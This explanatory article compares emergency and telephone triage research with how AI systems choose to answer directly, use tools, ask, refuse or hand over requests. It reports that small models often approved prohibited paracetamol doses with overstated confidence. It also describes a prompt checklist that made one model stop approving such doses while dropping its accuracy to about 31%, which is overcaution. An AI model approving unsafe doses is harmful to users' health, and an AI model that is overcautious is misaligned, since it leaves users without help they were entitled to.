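# When AI systems should use tools, check their answers or refuse: lessons from clinical triage research

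## What do clinical triage and AI routing decisions have in common?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Nurses do it when patients arrive at emergency departments or telephone for advice, usually within minutes and before anyone knows what is wrong. An AI system that answers questions faces a similar choice. It can answer a request from what it has already learned, or it can do something slower: look the matter up, run a calculation, check a draft, ask a question, decline, or pass the request to a person. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how often triage rates patients' needs too low or too high. Research on the AI choice is much newer and has several of the same measurement problems.

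When someone with chest pain calls the out-of-hours doctors' service in Alkmaar, in the Netherlands, a trained triage nurse answers, supervised by doctors on site, according to the study plan *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* (2020). The nurse cannot examine the caller or run a test. The nurse first checks for signs of failing circulation, then asks about the pain's type, duration, severity, course and location, whether it spreads, and any other symptoms. The answers produce an urgency code from U1 to U5, and the top two codes mean care within an hour. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 such callers for six weeks. Thirty-six of them died or had an urgent condition that needed hospital treatment. The protocol had put 35 of those 36 in the urgent group, along with 196 of the 244 callers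 who had no such event.

A Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved the plan. It checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but missed that each dose was twice the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models, most of them small or no longer current. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. Similar problems arise when the right dose depends on the patient. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) describe inaccurate and inconsistent recommendations for people with kidney impairment.

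Clinical triage and AI routing both require choosing a route before the facts are confirmed. The nurse has to choose without knowing whether the caller is having a heart attack, and the model has to choose when the dose limit it learned in training may be wrong or wrongly applied.

### What triage decides

Triage produces a disposition, meaning where the patient should go and how soon, rather than a diagnosis. England's NHS tells users of its 111 online service that they will not get a diagnosis but will find out what help they need. The service asks about one main symptom and then recommends an emergency department, an urgent treatment centre, a callback from a nurse, a family doctor, a dentist, an optician, a pharmacy, or care at home.

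Telephone triage and emergency department triage involve different decisions. According to the nursing journal *American Nurse*, telephone nurses help patients find the right level of care, while emergency department nurses set acuity and the order in which patients are seen. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for a five-level urgency scale, describes the purpose of triage as sorting patients rapidly and giving priority to those in more immediate need. An AI system that routes a single request is closer to the telephone nurse, because it chooses a destination and usually has no queue to put in order.

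Triage is about urgency, so a decision can be right even when the patient turns out to be fine. For example, a patient who arrives unresponsive from low blood sugar belongs at the highest level of the triage scale but may go home the same day. Similarly, when routing, an AI system can correctly decide to read the label on a medicine without knowing what the label says.

### The routes open to a language model

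A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces answers and can send requests to other software. When it answers directly, it relies on information from its training, which may be outdated, garbled or missing. A tool call is a request from the model to outside software, such as a search engine or a calculator, whose result the model then uses. Retrieval means looking up outside documents or data before answering. Computation means having a program do a calculation exactly. Verification means checking a draft, against a source or by a second method, before the user sees it. Refusal means declining to answer some or all of the request.

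One question from the test by Kousar and colleagues shows how the routes differ. A user had taken 500 mg of paracetamol, which did not work well enough, and asked whether another 500 mg would be all right.

| Route | What the system does | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Replies from training alone | Says yes or no to the second 500 mg |
| Retrieve | Looks up a document or database | Reads the dose and waiting time on the product label |
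| Compute | Sends a calculation to a program | Adds up the last 24 hours of doses |
| Verify | Drafts an answer, then checks it | Compares the draft with the label's limits |
| Ask | Puts a question to the user | Asks when the user took the first 500 mg |
| Refuse | Declines the request | Gives no advice on the dose |
| Hand over | Passes the request to a person | Sends the user to a pharmacist |

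Escalation means taking any route other than answering directly. Each of these routes brings in more help or more caution. The routing policy is the rule for choosing among all the routes. Developers may write it as instructions, or a model may learn it in training.

Unlike urgency codes, these routes can't be ranked from lowest to highest. In the paracetamol case, the system has to ask when the first dose was taken, because no label contains that information. A system that escalates to a lookup instead can get correct material back and still miss the problem. Kousar and colleagues tested something close to this wrong choice by giving all eight models a sheet of drug facts. Accuracy rose for every model, by a median of 3.7 percentage points, but six became worse at noticing that a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

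### Two kinds of error

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower urgency than the reference standard indicates, and overtriage means giving a higher one. The reference standard is the independent judgement or outcome against which researchers score the decision. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* (2026) uses the usual method. It groups five colour levels into urgent (red and orange) and non-urgent (yellow, green and blue). A patient in the non-urgent group who goes on to have one of the study's defined acute outcomes counts as undertriaged, and a patient in the urgent group who has none counts as overtriaged.

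Undertriage and overtriage cause different harms. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe undertriage as sending a sick person home and overtriage as filling crowded emergency departments with people who could have waited. The harm from undertriage also varies by condition. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025) covers 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a severe type of heart attack, a third of whom were undertriaged. Undertriage was associated with later treatment for the haemorrhages and torn aortas, but not for the heart attacks. Undertriaged haemorrhage patients had scans ordered 2.4 minutes later and, if they received blood pressure drugs, had those ordered 33.3 minutes later. The study can't measure overtriage because it doesn't include people who turned out to be fine.

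AI routing has two matching errors, under-escalation and over-escalation. A system under-escalates when it answers directly but another available route would have given a materially better result. It over-escalates when it uses another route but a direct answer would have been as good or better. The table shows the four outcomes next to the counts from Alkmaar, where an urgent code represents escalation and a major event within six weeks represents real need.

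| | Escalation would have helped (caller had a major event) | Direct answer as good or better (caller had no major event) |
|---|---|---|
| **System escalates** (urgent code) | Correct escalation: 35 callers | Over-escalation, or overtriage: 196 callers |
| **System answers directly** (non-urgent code) | Under-escalation, or undertriage: 1 caller | Correct direct answer: 48 callers |

Three measures recur in both fields. Sensitivity is the share of cases truly needing escalation that received it. In Alkmaar, this was 35 of 36, or 97%. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly need escalation, which was 36 of 280, or 13%, in the same study. The true rate among chest pain callers there may be lower, since staff completed the study questions for only 280 of 1,254 eligible callers, and those 280 appeared to be at higher risk than the rest. Calibration is how closely stated confidence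 matches the actual frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

A low base rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. Triage in Alkmaar had 97% sensitivity, but only 35 of its 231 urgent codes, about 15%, went to someone who had a major event. Calibration matters because a routing policy often escalates when the model's estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. A 90% threshold offers little protection if the model is right only half the time when its stated confidence is 90%. In the dosing test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 23.4 to 40.5 percentage points across models.

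A triage protocol or an AI system can reduce one of the two errors by accepting more of the other. After the Alkmaar study closed, the Dutch protocol changed, and Manten and colleagues applied the new version to the same 280 callers. It marked 94 as urgent instead of 231, and missed 22 of the 36 major events. The records lacked some of the answers that the new version needs, which may exaggerate the drop. Kousar and colleagues saw the opposite shift when they added a checklist to the prompt as a reminder to check doses, timing and missing information. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, so it would have looked like the best system in the test if only false approvals had been reported. But its overall accuracy fell to 30.9%, which works out to about 31 correct answers on the 188 questions that had a definite yes or no.

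The choice of reference standard also changes what counts as a mistake. Manten and colleagues score each decision by what later happened to the caller, while Janiszewski and colleagues score it against a disposition that nurse editors fixed in advance from written guidelines. If a caller's crushing chest pain turns out to come from a strained muscle, an urgent code is overtriage by the outcome but may be correct by the guidelines. Outcome scoring uses information the nurse could not have had, so even a good nurse will have many decisions recorded as overtriage. The definitions of under-escalation and over-escalation also rely on hindsight.

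### Where the comparison is weak

Most triage research has nothing to do with AI tool use. The studies from Alkmaar and Gothenburg only compare urgency codes with patients' outcomes. On the AI side, *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes its framework for tool calls from rational choice theory, without reference to medicine. Janiszewski and colleagues use language models to triage patients, and they are developing a version that would ask the caller for missing facts or defer to a nurse, which is routing in the sense used here. Comparing undertriage with under-escalation is therefore an analogy that none of these authors draws. AI research can borrow some definitions and ways of measuring from triage research, but not its numbers. For example, nobody can infer from 97% sensitivity in Alkmaar how often a model should search the web.

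Scarcity is a difference between clinical triage and AI routing, but a limited one. Patients in a waiting room compete for beds and staff, whereas most tool calls use only money and time. In one test by Wu and colleagues, web searches for a set of 500 questions cost a few dollars. But the Emergency Nurses Association wants the urgency level to reflect the patient's risk, not crowding in the department, and describes pressure on nurses to downgrade patients when beds run short as dangerous. Triage nurses, too, should therefore judge need first and ration afterwards. Some AI systems also ration. If a system may make only a fixed number of calls, the best policy uses them on the questions with the most to gain, and a system that hands requests to people uses staff time, which is as scarce as it is in a clinic.

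Help can also do damage. Wu and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1, once without the tool, $s_{NT}(x)$, and once with the tool forced, $s_{AT}(x)$. The model has a need for the tool when $s_{NT}(x)$ falls below an acceptable level. The tool's utility is the difference:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{AT}(x) - s_{NT}(x)$$

A search cannot improve an answer that is already perfect, so its utility can only be zero or negative, and forced searches did make some good answers worse. A search also has no utility if the model cannot answer unaided but the search returns nothing useful. By the definitions above, that search is an over-escalation even though the model needed help. Triage studies have no equivalent category, because they count a seriously ill caller as urgent whether or not the hospital can do anything.

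A triage nurse assesses someone else's condition, whereas a model that chooses its own route has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, using the same computation that may be producing the error. The closest clinical equivalent would be a nurse deciding when to distrust their own judgement, which urgency codes do not measure.

The last difference is that AI researchers can try different routes on the same case. Nobody can send one patient both home and to hospital and compare the results. Triage researchers can partly get around this with vignettes, which are written cases that many nurses can judge, or with simulated patients, who are actors presenting a scripted case to a real service. With a language model, Wu and colleagues could run each question without the tool, with the tool forced, and with the choice left to the model. This comparison works only where someone can score the answers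 reliably, and for open-ended questions they had to use another language model as the judge. Running the same route again is a much weaker check, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent model in the dosing test, matched its own most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs, but that answer was correct for 54.8% of the questions.

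## How does the Emergency Severity Index sort patients, and how often is it wrong?

The Emergency Severity Index is a five-level scale for ranking patients as they arrive at an emergency department, with level 1 the most urgent. Two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association, which now owns it, reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The largest study of its accuracy found undertriage in only 3.3% of visits, but found that about a third of critically ill patients were assigned level 3, 4 or 5. Both figures come from the same records, and the difference between them matters when measuring an AI routing policy.

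### The four decision points

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The first, point A, is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs, or rapid fluids or blood. If so, the patient is level 1. Tests do not count as interventions, so needing an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke does not make a patient level 1.

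At point B, the nurse assigns level 2 to patients who may soon get worse, who are newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or who are in severe pain or distress. This step takes judgement. A pain score of 7 out of 10 is a reason to consider level 2 but doesn't require it. A patient who rates the pain of an injured limb at 10 can usually wait with ice and painkillers, while one with severe pain from a kidney stone belongs at level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy at point B at about 43%.

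Only patients who seem safe to wait reach point C, where the nurse predicts how many types of resource they will need. Patients who need none are assigned level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions don't count.

At point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. In adults, the readings of concern are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. The current handbook calls these "high-risk" vital signs, and earlier editions called them "danger zone" vital signs. If a patient has any of them, the nurse must reconsider the level but doesn't have to raise it.

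| Decision point | Woman of 34 with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation | Woman of 72 with an infected cat bite and chronic lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| A: lifesaving intervention now? | No | No |
| B: high risk, confusion or severe distress? | No | No |
| C: how many resources? | Two or more: blood tests, fluids into a vein, a CT scan | Two: blood tests, antibiotics into a vein |
| Level so far | 3 | 3 |
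| D: high-risk vital signs? | Heart rate 102, all else normal | Heart rate 105, 24 breaths a minute, oxygen 91% |
| Final level | 3 | 2 |

The younger woman's heart rate is barely over the limit and nothing else is wrong, so she stays at level 3. The older woman's bite could be causing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and her inhaled steroids may be weakening her immune response. Her bad lungs could also explain her readings, since her oxygen is usually 90% to 91% at home, but the handbook warns against accepting that explanation too readily.

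This order puts danger before workload. A routing policy could do the same by assessing first how much harm a wrong direct answer could do, then how much work the request needs. The potential harm often doesn't match the amount of work. The paracetamol question in the previous section needs one look at a label, while tidying a long bibliography may take dozens of tool calls, but only a mistake about the paracetamol could injure someone. Point D suggests a quick second check. For example, a system could reconsider its decision to answer directly whenever its draft contains a drug dose.

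### Five million visits in California

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 hospital emergency departments in the Kaiser Permanente Northern California health system. The departments used version 4 of the index. The Emergency Nurses Association describes the algorithm in version 5 as fundamentally unchanged, but Sax and colleagues caution against applying their results to version 5.

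Five million records were too many to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote definitions of error that a computer could apply. They sorted treatments and events into four grades of seriousness. Grade 1 covers death in the department and lifesaving steps within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care. Grade 2 covers the same steps taken later, along with some other critical drugs and treatments. The computer then compared each patient's triage level with what happened during the visit.

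| Level given at triage | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two resources and no grade 1 or 2 treatment |
| 2 | A grade 1 treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A grade 1 or 2 treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, any graded treatment, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any graded treatment, or admission | Not possible |

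By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 176,131 visits (3.3%) and overtriaged 1,537,129 (28.9%), so the level was wrong in nearly a third of cases. Sax and colleagues defined critically ill patients as those who went on to have a grade 1 or 2 treatment. Nurses had put 65.9% of these patients at level 1 or 2 (the sensitivity). Undertriage was three times as common at the worst hospital as at the best.

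### Why 3.3% and a third are both true

The two figures have different denominators. The undertriage rate is a share of all visits, and most visits are not by critically ill people.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 visits are by critically ill patients, and nurses give 33 of those patients level 1 or 2 and miss the other 17. Sensitivity is 33 out of 50, or 66%, but the 17 misses are only 1.7% of all visits. If nurses also make 16 less serious errors, such as giving level 5 to someone who turns out to need an X-ray, the undertriage rate is 17 plus 16 out of 1,000, or 3.3%. A nurse who gave all 1,000 patients level 3 without looking at them would miss every critically ill patient and still have an undertriage rate of only 5%.

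Critical illness was even rarer in the California data. Sax and colleagues counted 57,794 cases of "meaningful" undertriage, a category that includes every critically ill patient placed at levels 3 to 5 and some less serious errors. The third of critically ill patients who were placed at those levels therefore made up no more than 1.1% of visits, so at most about 3% of visits involved critical illness.

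Most of these missed patients had grade 2 treatments. Nurses put 39% of the patients who needed a grade 1 treatment at level 1, 47% at level 2 and 14% at levels 3 to 5. The 47% are undertriaged by the study's definitions but count as successes in the 65.9% figure, because level 2 is still in the urgent group. Concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, a common grade 2 treatment, accounted for 11,984 of the undertriaged visits at level 3.

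The same arithmetic applies to AI routing. If 1% of requests need escalation, a system that always answers directly has an under-escalation rate of only 1%, but its sensitivity is zero because it escalates none of the requests that need it. A developer who reports only the under-escalation rate tells readers almost nothing about how the system handles those requests.

A mistake about denominators may also explain why Kaiser Permanente's summary of its own study gives a different overtriage rate from the paper. The summary, *Widely used triage method overestimates severity of a quarter of emergency department patients*, gives about 25% without explaining the figure, while the paper gives 28.9%. The paper's later change of title doesn't explain the difference, because the abstract under the original title, *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), also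 gives 28.9%. The 25% most likely comes from the 373,958 visits that Sax and colleagues classed as "meaningful" overtriage, in which a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources. Those were 24.3% of the overtriaged visits, but only 7% of all visits. If this guess is right, the summary presented a percentage of overtriaged visits as a percentage of all visits.

### Which patients get the wrong level

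Error rates can also differ widely between groups, which an average doesn't show. Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by white patients. After adjusting for age, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that, compared with white patients, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men. The gap was widest between Black men and white women, at 41.0% for undertriage and 9.9% for overtriage.

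The risk of undertriage also varied with medical history. It was 30.3% higher for patients taking insulin or sulfonylureas (diabetes drugs that can cause low blood sugar), 22.4% higher for those with many existing illnesses, and 36.7% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. This information is often in the patient's electronic record, but a nurse with a few minutes per patient may not find it. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging it automatically.

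The same level can also carry different risks for different patients. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level-Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 stays at one US academic hospital. Patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death, or of admission to intensive care within 24 hours, as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same level. The index was also worse at separating critical patients from others in the older group. Its C statistic, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect, was 0.754 for the older group and 0.818 for the younger. A single confidence threshold for an AI system could fail in the same way if answers given with 80% confidence were correct more often for history questions than for questions about drug doses.

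### Children, and a hospital in Brazil

Triage was much less accurate for children than for adults in the same 21 departments. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), a second study led by Dana Sax, covered 1,016,816 visits by patients up to 18 years old. The assigned urgency was correct in 34.1% of visits, too high in 58.5% and too low (undertriage) in 7.4%. Undertriage was more common among boys, children aged six and over, and those with other illnesses. It was also more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among white children.

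Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found similar overall rates for mental and behavioural health visits. They had enough data to classify 74,564 visits to 15 US emergency departments by patients aged 5 to 17. Of these, 57.1% were overtriaged, 8.5% were undertriaged and 34.4% were triaged correctly.

The overtriage figure is hard to trust, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overtriage may have been correct triage. The handbook tells nurses to give level 2 to patients who may harm themselves or others, and the nurses in this study gave level 2 in 83.5% of visits. The study's data did not record this risk. A suicidal child with normal vital signs, little pain, full alertness and no emergency drugs would therefore count as overtriaged, even though the nurse had followed the handbook.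 The child would still count as overtriaged if admitted to hospital, and about half of the children at the top two levels were admitted, kept for observation or died.

The raw undertriage rates were almost the same for Black children (8.3%) and white children (8.5%). But Hoffmann and colleagues found differences after they adjusted for hospital, age and other factors, and compared undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones. The odds of undertriage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children than for white children. Children who preferred Spanish had 31% higher odds than those who preferred English.

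Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, used a different standard to judge triage accuracy in 96,071 adult visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. At the end of each visit, the treating doctor entered a second triage level, knowing what care the patient had used and the outcome. Hinson and colleagues combined levels 1 and 2, and levels 4 and 5, so that only errors likely to affect care would count. The nurse's group differed from the doctor's in 16,426 visits, or 17%.

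In Brazil, undertriage was about as common as overtriage, while in California overtriage was almost nine times as common as undertriage. The nurses in Porto Alegre had formal training, competency exams and annual refreshers, which may have helped. But the studies defined error so differently that the totals can't show which nurses triaged better. Patients with a heart rate of 49 or below had about two and a half times the odds of receiving level 3 when the doctor later chose level 1 or 2, and the vital-sign limits at point D include a fast heart rate but not a slow one. Very low oxygen saturation carried about twice the odds, even though the index has a limit for it, so nurses must sometimes have seen the low reading and kept the level, or not taken a reading.

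### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often test a triage scale by checking whether two people give the same patient the same level. They usually report kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Hinson and colleagues cite kappa values from 0.46 to 0.91 for the index. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a review of several scales for children, gives 0.747 for agreement between nurses. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, a single-centre study, gives 0.701 for agreement between a nurse and a doctor.

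These values are respectable, but they don't measure how often the level is right. If two nurses both give level 3 to a patient with sepsis, they agree completely, but treatment is still delayed. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from shared training and blind spots. Low agreement is more informative, because when two nurses give the same patient different levels, at least one must be wrong.

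Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) had nurses at four Swiss hospitals score the same 30 written cases to measure accuracy and agreement separately (*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*). Unlike real patients, written cases have an answer fixed in advance. The Emergency Nurses Association gives an accuracy of 59%, citing this study and one other.

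### How good is the reference standard?

Researchers have to infer a real patient's correct triage level from what happened later, but the level the patient was given affects those events. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that it influences which resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. EMRA, an association of US trainee emergency doctors, warns its members about "triage cueing bias", in which a low-urgency level leads a doctor to expect nothing serious.

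Suppose a patient could plausibly be level 3 or level 5. If she is assigned level 3, she goes to the main department, where a doctor orders blood tests and a scan. Those count as two resources, which matches level 3. If she is assigned level 5, she goes to an area for minor cases, where a doctor examines her and sends her home with tablets, using none of the resources that would rule out level 5. Sax and colleagues' method would count either decision as correct, and to the extent that this happens, it makes triage look more accurate than it is.

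Changes in a patient's condition after triage can also make triage look less accurate than it was. A patient whom nurses rightly send through quickly may recover before needing much treatment and look overtriaged, while one who deteriorates unexpectedly in the waiting room may look undertriaged. Sax and colleagues recorded when each critical treatment took place, partly to account for such changes, but they acknowledge that they could not do so fully.

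Some of the overtriage in California also comes from the definitions. Under the handbook, a health worker with a fresh needle-stick injury gets level 2, because drugs to prevent infection must start quickly. If that person needs only a blood test and tablets, the visit uses one resource and counts as overtriage. Stitches are a resource in the index, but Sax and colleagues left them out because the hospitals' records did not list them consistently. A patient who correctly received level 4 for a cut that needed only stitches would count as overtriaged too. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were.

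The same doubt applies to differences between groups. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that if doctors give some groups too many or too few tests, biased care after triage can look like a triage error. The studies also disagree about older people. Compared with adults under 30, patients aged 80 and over in California had a 34% lower risk of undertriage, while patients aged 70 and over in Brazil had higher odds of it. The studies differ in both their hospitals and their standards for correct triage. In California, an older patient at level 3 who used several resources counted as correctly triaged unless a critical treatment followed, whereas in Brazil the doctor could decide that the same patient should have been level 2.

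Sax and colleagues defend their method mainly by comparing it with clinicians' judgement. They revised the definitions while reviewing more than 400 records, until reviewers agreed with the computer's results over 90% of the time. Pairs of clinicians then judged another 200 records without seeing the computer's results, and agreement was 96%. The remaining disagreements mostly involved pain, long consultations and social or psychological difficulties, which the computer could not easily detect. Sax and colleagues also note that over 75% of earlier studies relied on expert opinion about past records or simulated cases, usually with small samples.

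The checks are good evidence that the computer applied the definitions as intended, and its consistency helps when comparing hospitals or years. They are weaker evidence that the definitions are right, because the eight clinicians who did the checks also wrote the definitions. Hinson and colleagues defend their standard by showing that undertriaged patients were more likely to be admitted or to have a critical outcome. But the doctors knew those outcomes when they chose the levels, so some association was almost guaranteed.

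Death and admission to intensive care are harder to dispute than a count of tests. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, combined results from 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found a sensitivity of about 82% for either outcome. The 65.9% from California concerns a different set of patients, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Death is also an incomplete measure of urgency, since some level 1 patients go home the same day. Wandl and colleagues state that no generally accepted reference standard exists. Applying the written protocol to the facts recorded at triage, or using simulated patients, avoids some of the circularity, but neither method shows whether the protocol itself is right.

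An AI developer who judges a routing policy from the logs it produced faces the same circularity. If a model searches the web before every answer, every answer will cite search results, and a reviewer may conclude that the searches were necessary. The developer can avoid this by also running the same questions without search, as Wu and colleagues did.

The index misses about one critical patient in five. Wandl and colleagues still consider it reasonably good for its purpose because doctors and nurses examine patients again after triage and can correct the level. A language model's direct answer usually goes straight to the user, so a routing error is less likely to be caught.

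## How do nurses triage by telephone, and how safe are their decisions?

A telephone nurse can't see the patient, and a patient told to stay at home might never be examined. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, report that 38% of the 3.3 million calls to Dutch out-of-hours centres in 2005 ended in self-care advice. Estimates of how often telephone triage is safe range from 46% to 97%, depending mostly on which callers researchers counted and how they judged the decisions.

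### A call from start to finish

Most US states require nurses who give advice by telephone to follow standard written guidelines. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026) explains how to use one such set, which has 268 guidelines for adults and 265 for children.

The nurse first asks the caller to describe the problem, and tries to identify the most serious symptom within a minute. Unless the problem sounds life-threatening, the nurse then asks a few questions about long-term illnesses, medicines and recent hospital visits. Next, the nurse picks the guideline for the main complaint. If the main complaint isn't clear, the nurse asks which symptom worries the caller most. If the caller names fever but has other symptoms too, the nurse uses the next most worrying symptom instead, because the guidelines for other complaints already cover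 fever. Between 5% and 10% of calls need two guidelines, in which case the nurse goes with the more urgent of the two results.

Each guideline is a list of questions grouped by disposition, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. The nurse must know the answer to every question in one group before moving down to the next, but can skip any that the caller has already answered. The first "yes" settles the disposition, and the nurse stops asking. These are three of the questions for women with abdominal pain:

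| Question, in order | Disposition if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has mild to moderate pain been constant for more than 2 hours? | Emergency department or urgent care now, or the doctor's office if its policy allows |
| Has mild pain come and gone for more than 48 hours? | Doctor's office today or tomorrow |
| Has the pain persisted or kept returning for more than 4 weeks? | Doctor's office within 2 weeks |

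A woman whose mild pain has been constant since breakfast answers "yes" to the first of these questions, and the doctor who examines her can take the rest of the history. If the nurse advises a woman to stay at home, she has already answered "no" to every question for the more urgent levels of care. A routing policy that worked the same way could escalate a request at the first warning sign without assessing the rest of it, but would have to rule out every sign on its list before answering directly.

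Nurses give callers who don't need to come in immediately two or three pieces of advice, and may ask them to repeat it in their own words. The nurse ends the call by explaining which changes should prompt the caller to call back. For a child whose main symptom is a sore throat, the caller should call back if the sore throat lasts over 48 hours, a fever lasts over three days, or the child gets worse.

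### When nurses overrule the guideline

Nurses may always choose a more urgent disposition than the guideline gives. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content lists a complicated medical history, several fairly serious symptoms and a long journey to care as good reasons to do so. A patient who sounds very sick or weak should come in immediately, even if every answer to the triage questions was "no". Choosing a less urgent disposition is discouraged and may have legal consequences.

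Nurses mostly follow that pattern in practice. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) is based on recordings of 1,269 Dutch calls about a possible stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a "mini-stroke" whose symptoms soon pass. In the Netherlands, software turns the caller's answers into an urgency level, which the nurse can change. Nurses changed it in 42.6% of these calls, and raised it in two-thirds of those cases.

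The changes made triage safer. Among patients who turned out to have a stroke, a mini-stroke or another life-threatening condition, the share given a high enough urgency rose from 72% to 86%. Supervising doctors, whom the nurses consulted in 59% of calls, contributed to this improvement. Specificity, the share of the other patients who correctly got a lower urgency, fell from 48% to 40%. Erkelens and colleagues conclude that the nurses improved safety without making triage less efficient, because the margins of error for the two specificity figures overlap. But they overlap by only one percentage point, and both figures describe the same patients, so the overlap is weak evidence that triage remained as efficient.

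Overruling can be much rarer, at 7.8% in *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children*, where children at each urgency level had similar outcomes whether or not the nurse had overruled the score. Doctors who review nurses' calls may instead lower the urgency more often than they raise it. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (2026), emergency doctors advised on 15,196 calls to a US nurse line. They agreed with the guideline software's recommendation in 56% of calls, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. The software had recommended immediate care in 73% of the calls, so there was more room to lower the urgency than to raise it.

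### Why one review gives 97%, 89% and 46%

Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, combined studies published up to 2009 and calculated three separate averages.

| Callers | Studies | Share of safe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All real callers | 10 | 97% |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 | 89% |
| Simulated patients with high-risk problems | 10 | 46% |

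For real callers, a decision counted as safe unless it underestimated the urgency or the care needed. Overtriage therefore counted as safe, and a service that sent every caller to hospital would have scored 100%.

The 97% is high partly because most callers aren't in danger, which is also why undertriage looked rare in California. If 5% of callers had a highly urgent problem and nurses handled only 46% of those safely, 97.3% of all decisions would still be safe as long as nurses handled every other call safely.

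That arithmetic can't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, since both figures describe urgent cases. Huibers and colleagues point to how researchers judged the decisions. In studies with simulated patients, researchers designed cases with one clear answer, fixed in advance, so they could detect every miss. When the callers were real, experts often reviewed the call afterwards, when several decisions might have seemed reasonable and the patient had often turned out to be less ill than feared. The settings also differed, as six of the simulated-patient studies tested emergency departments and urgent care.

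Results also varied widely around all three averages. With simulated patients, they ranged from 9% to 100% safe. One French study found 70% of its urgent calls unsafe, and without that study the average safe share for highly urgent callers rises from 89% to 93%. The review's discussion gives the unsafe share among real callers as about 10%, but that figure fits only the highly urgent callers, and the share for all callers is 3%.

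The 97% is a reasonable guide to what happens to an average caller. The 89% is closer to what matters for safety, though it relies on hindsight. The 46% is how often staff recognise dangers that researchers have planted in test calls. It depends on which dangers the researchers choose, so it can't be used as an error rate for real calls. None of these figures directly measures harm, because many patients who are triaged wrongly call again or see another doctor in time.

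Later reviews haven't narrowed the range much. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) covered ten systematic reviews. In one of them, the accuracy of telephone advice ranged from 44% to 98%, with a median of 75%, measured against several different standards for the right advice.

### What simulated patients can reveal

Actors playing simulated patients give certain facts only if asked, so researchers can tell which questions the nurses didn't ask. But researchers can test only the few cases they have written.

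Derkx and colleagues used the method at 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, and none of the centres noticed that the calls were simulated. Callers presented seven cases to each centre three times, making 357 calls in all. Six of the cases formed three nearly identical pairs, in which one hidden fact changed the right advice from staying at home to being seen that evening. In one pair, a parent asks whether to give paracetamol to a five-year-old boy who has been vomiting. In the second version, the boy fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, but the parent remembers this only if asked about a head injury. The other pairs were a nosebleed with or without unexplained bruises, and a fever with or without a recent trip for which the caller had taken antimalarial tablets irregularly.

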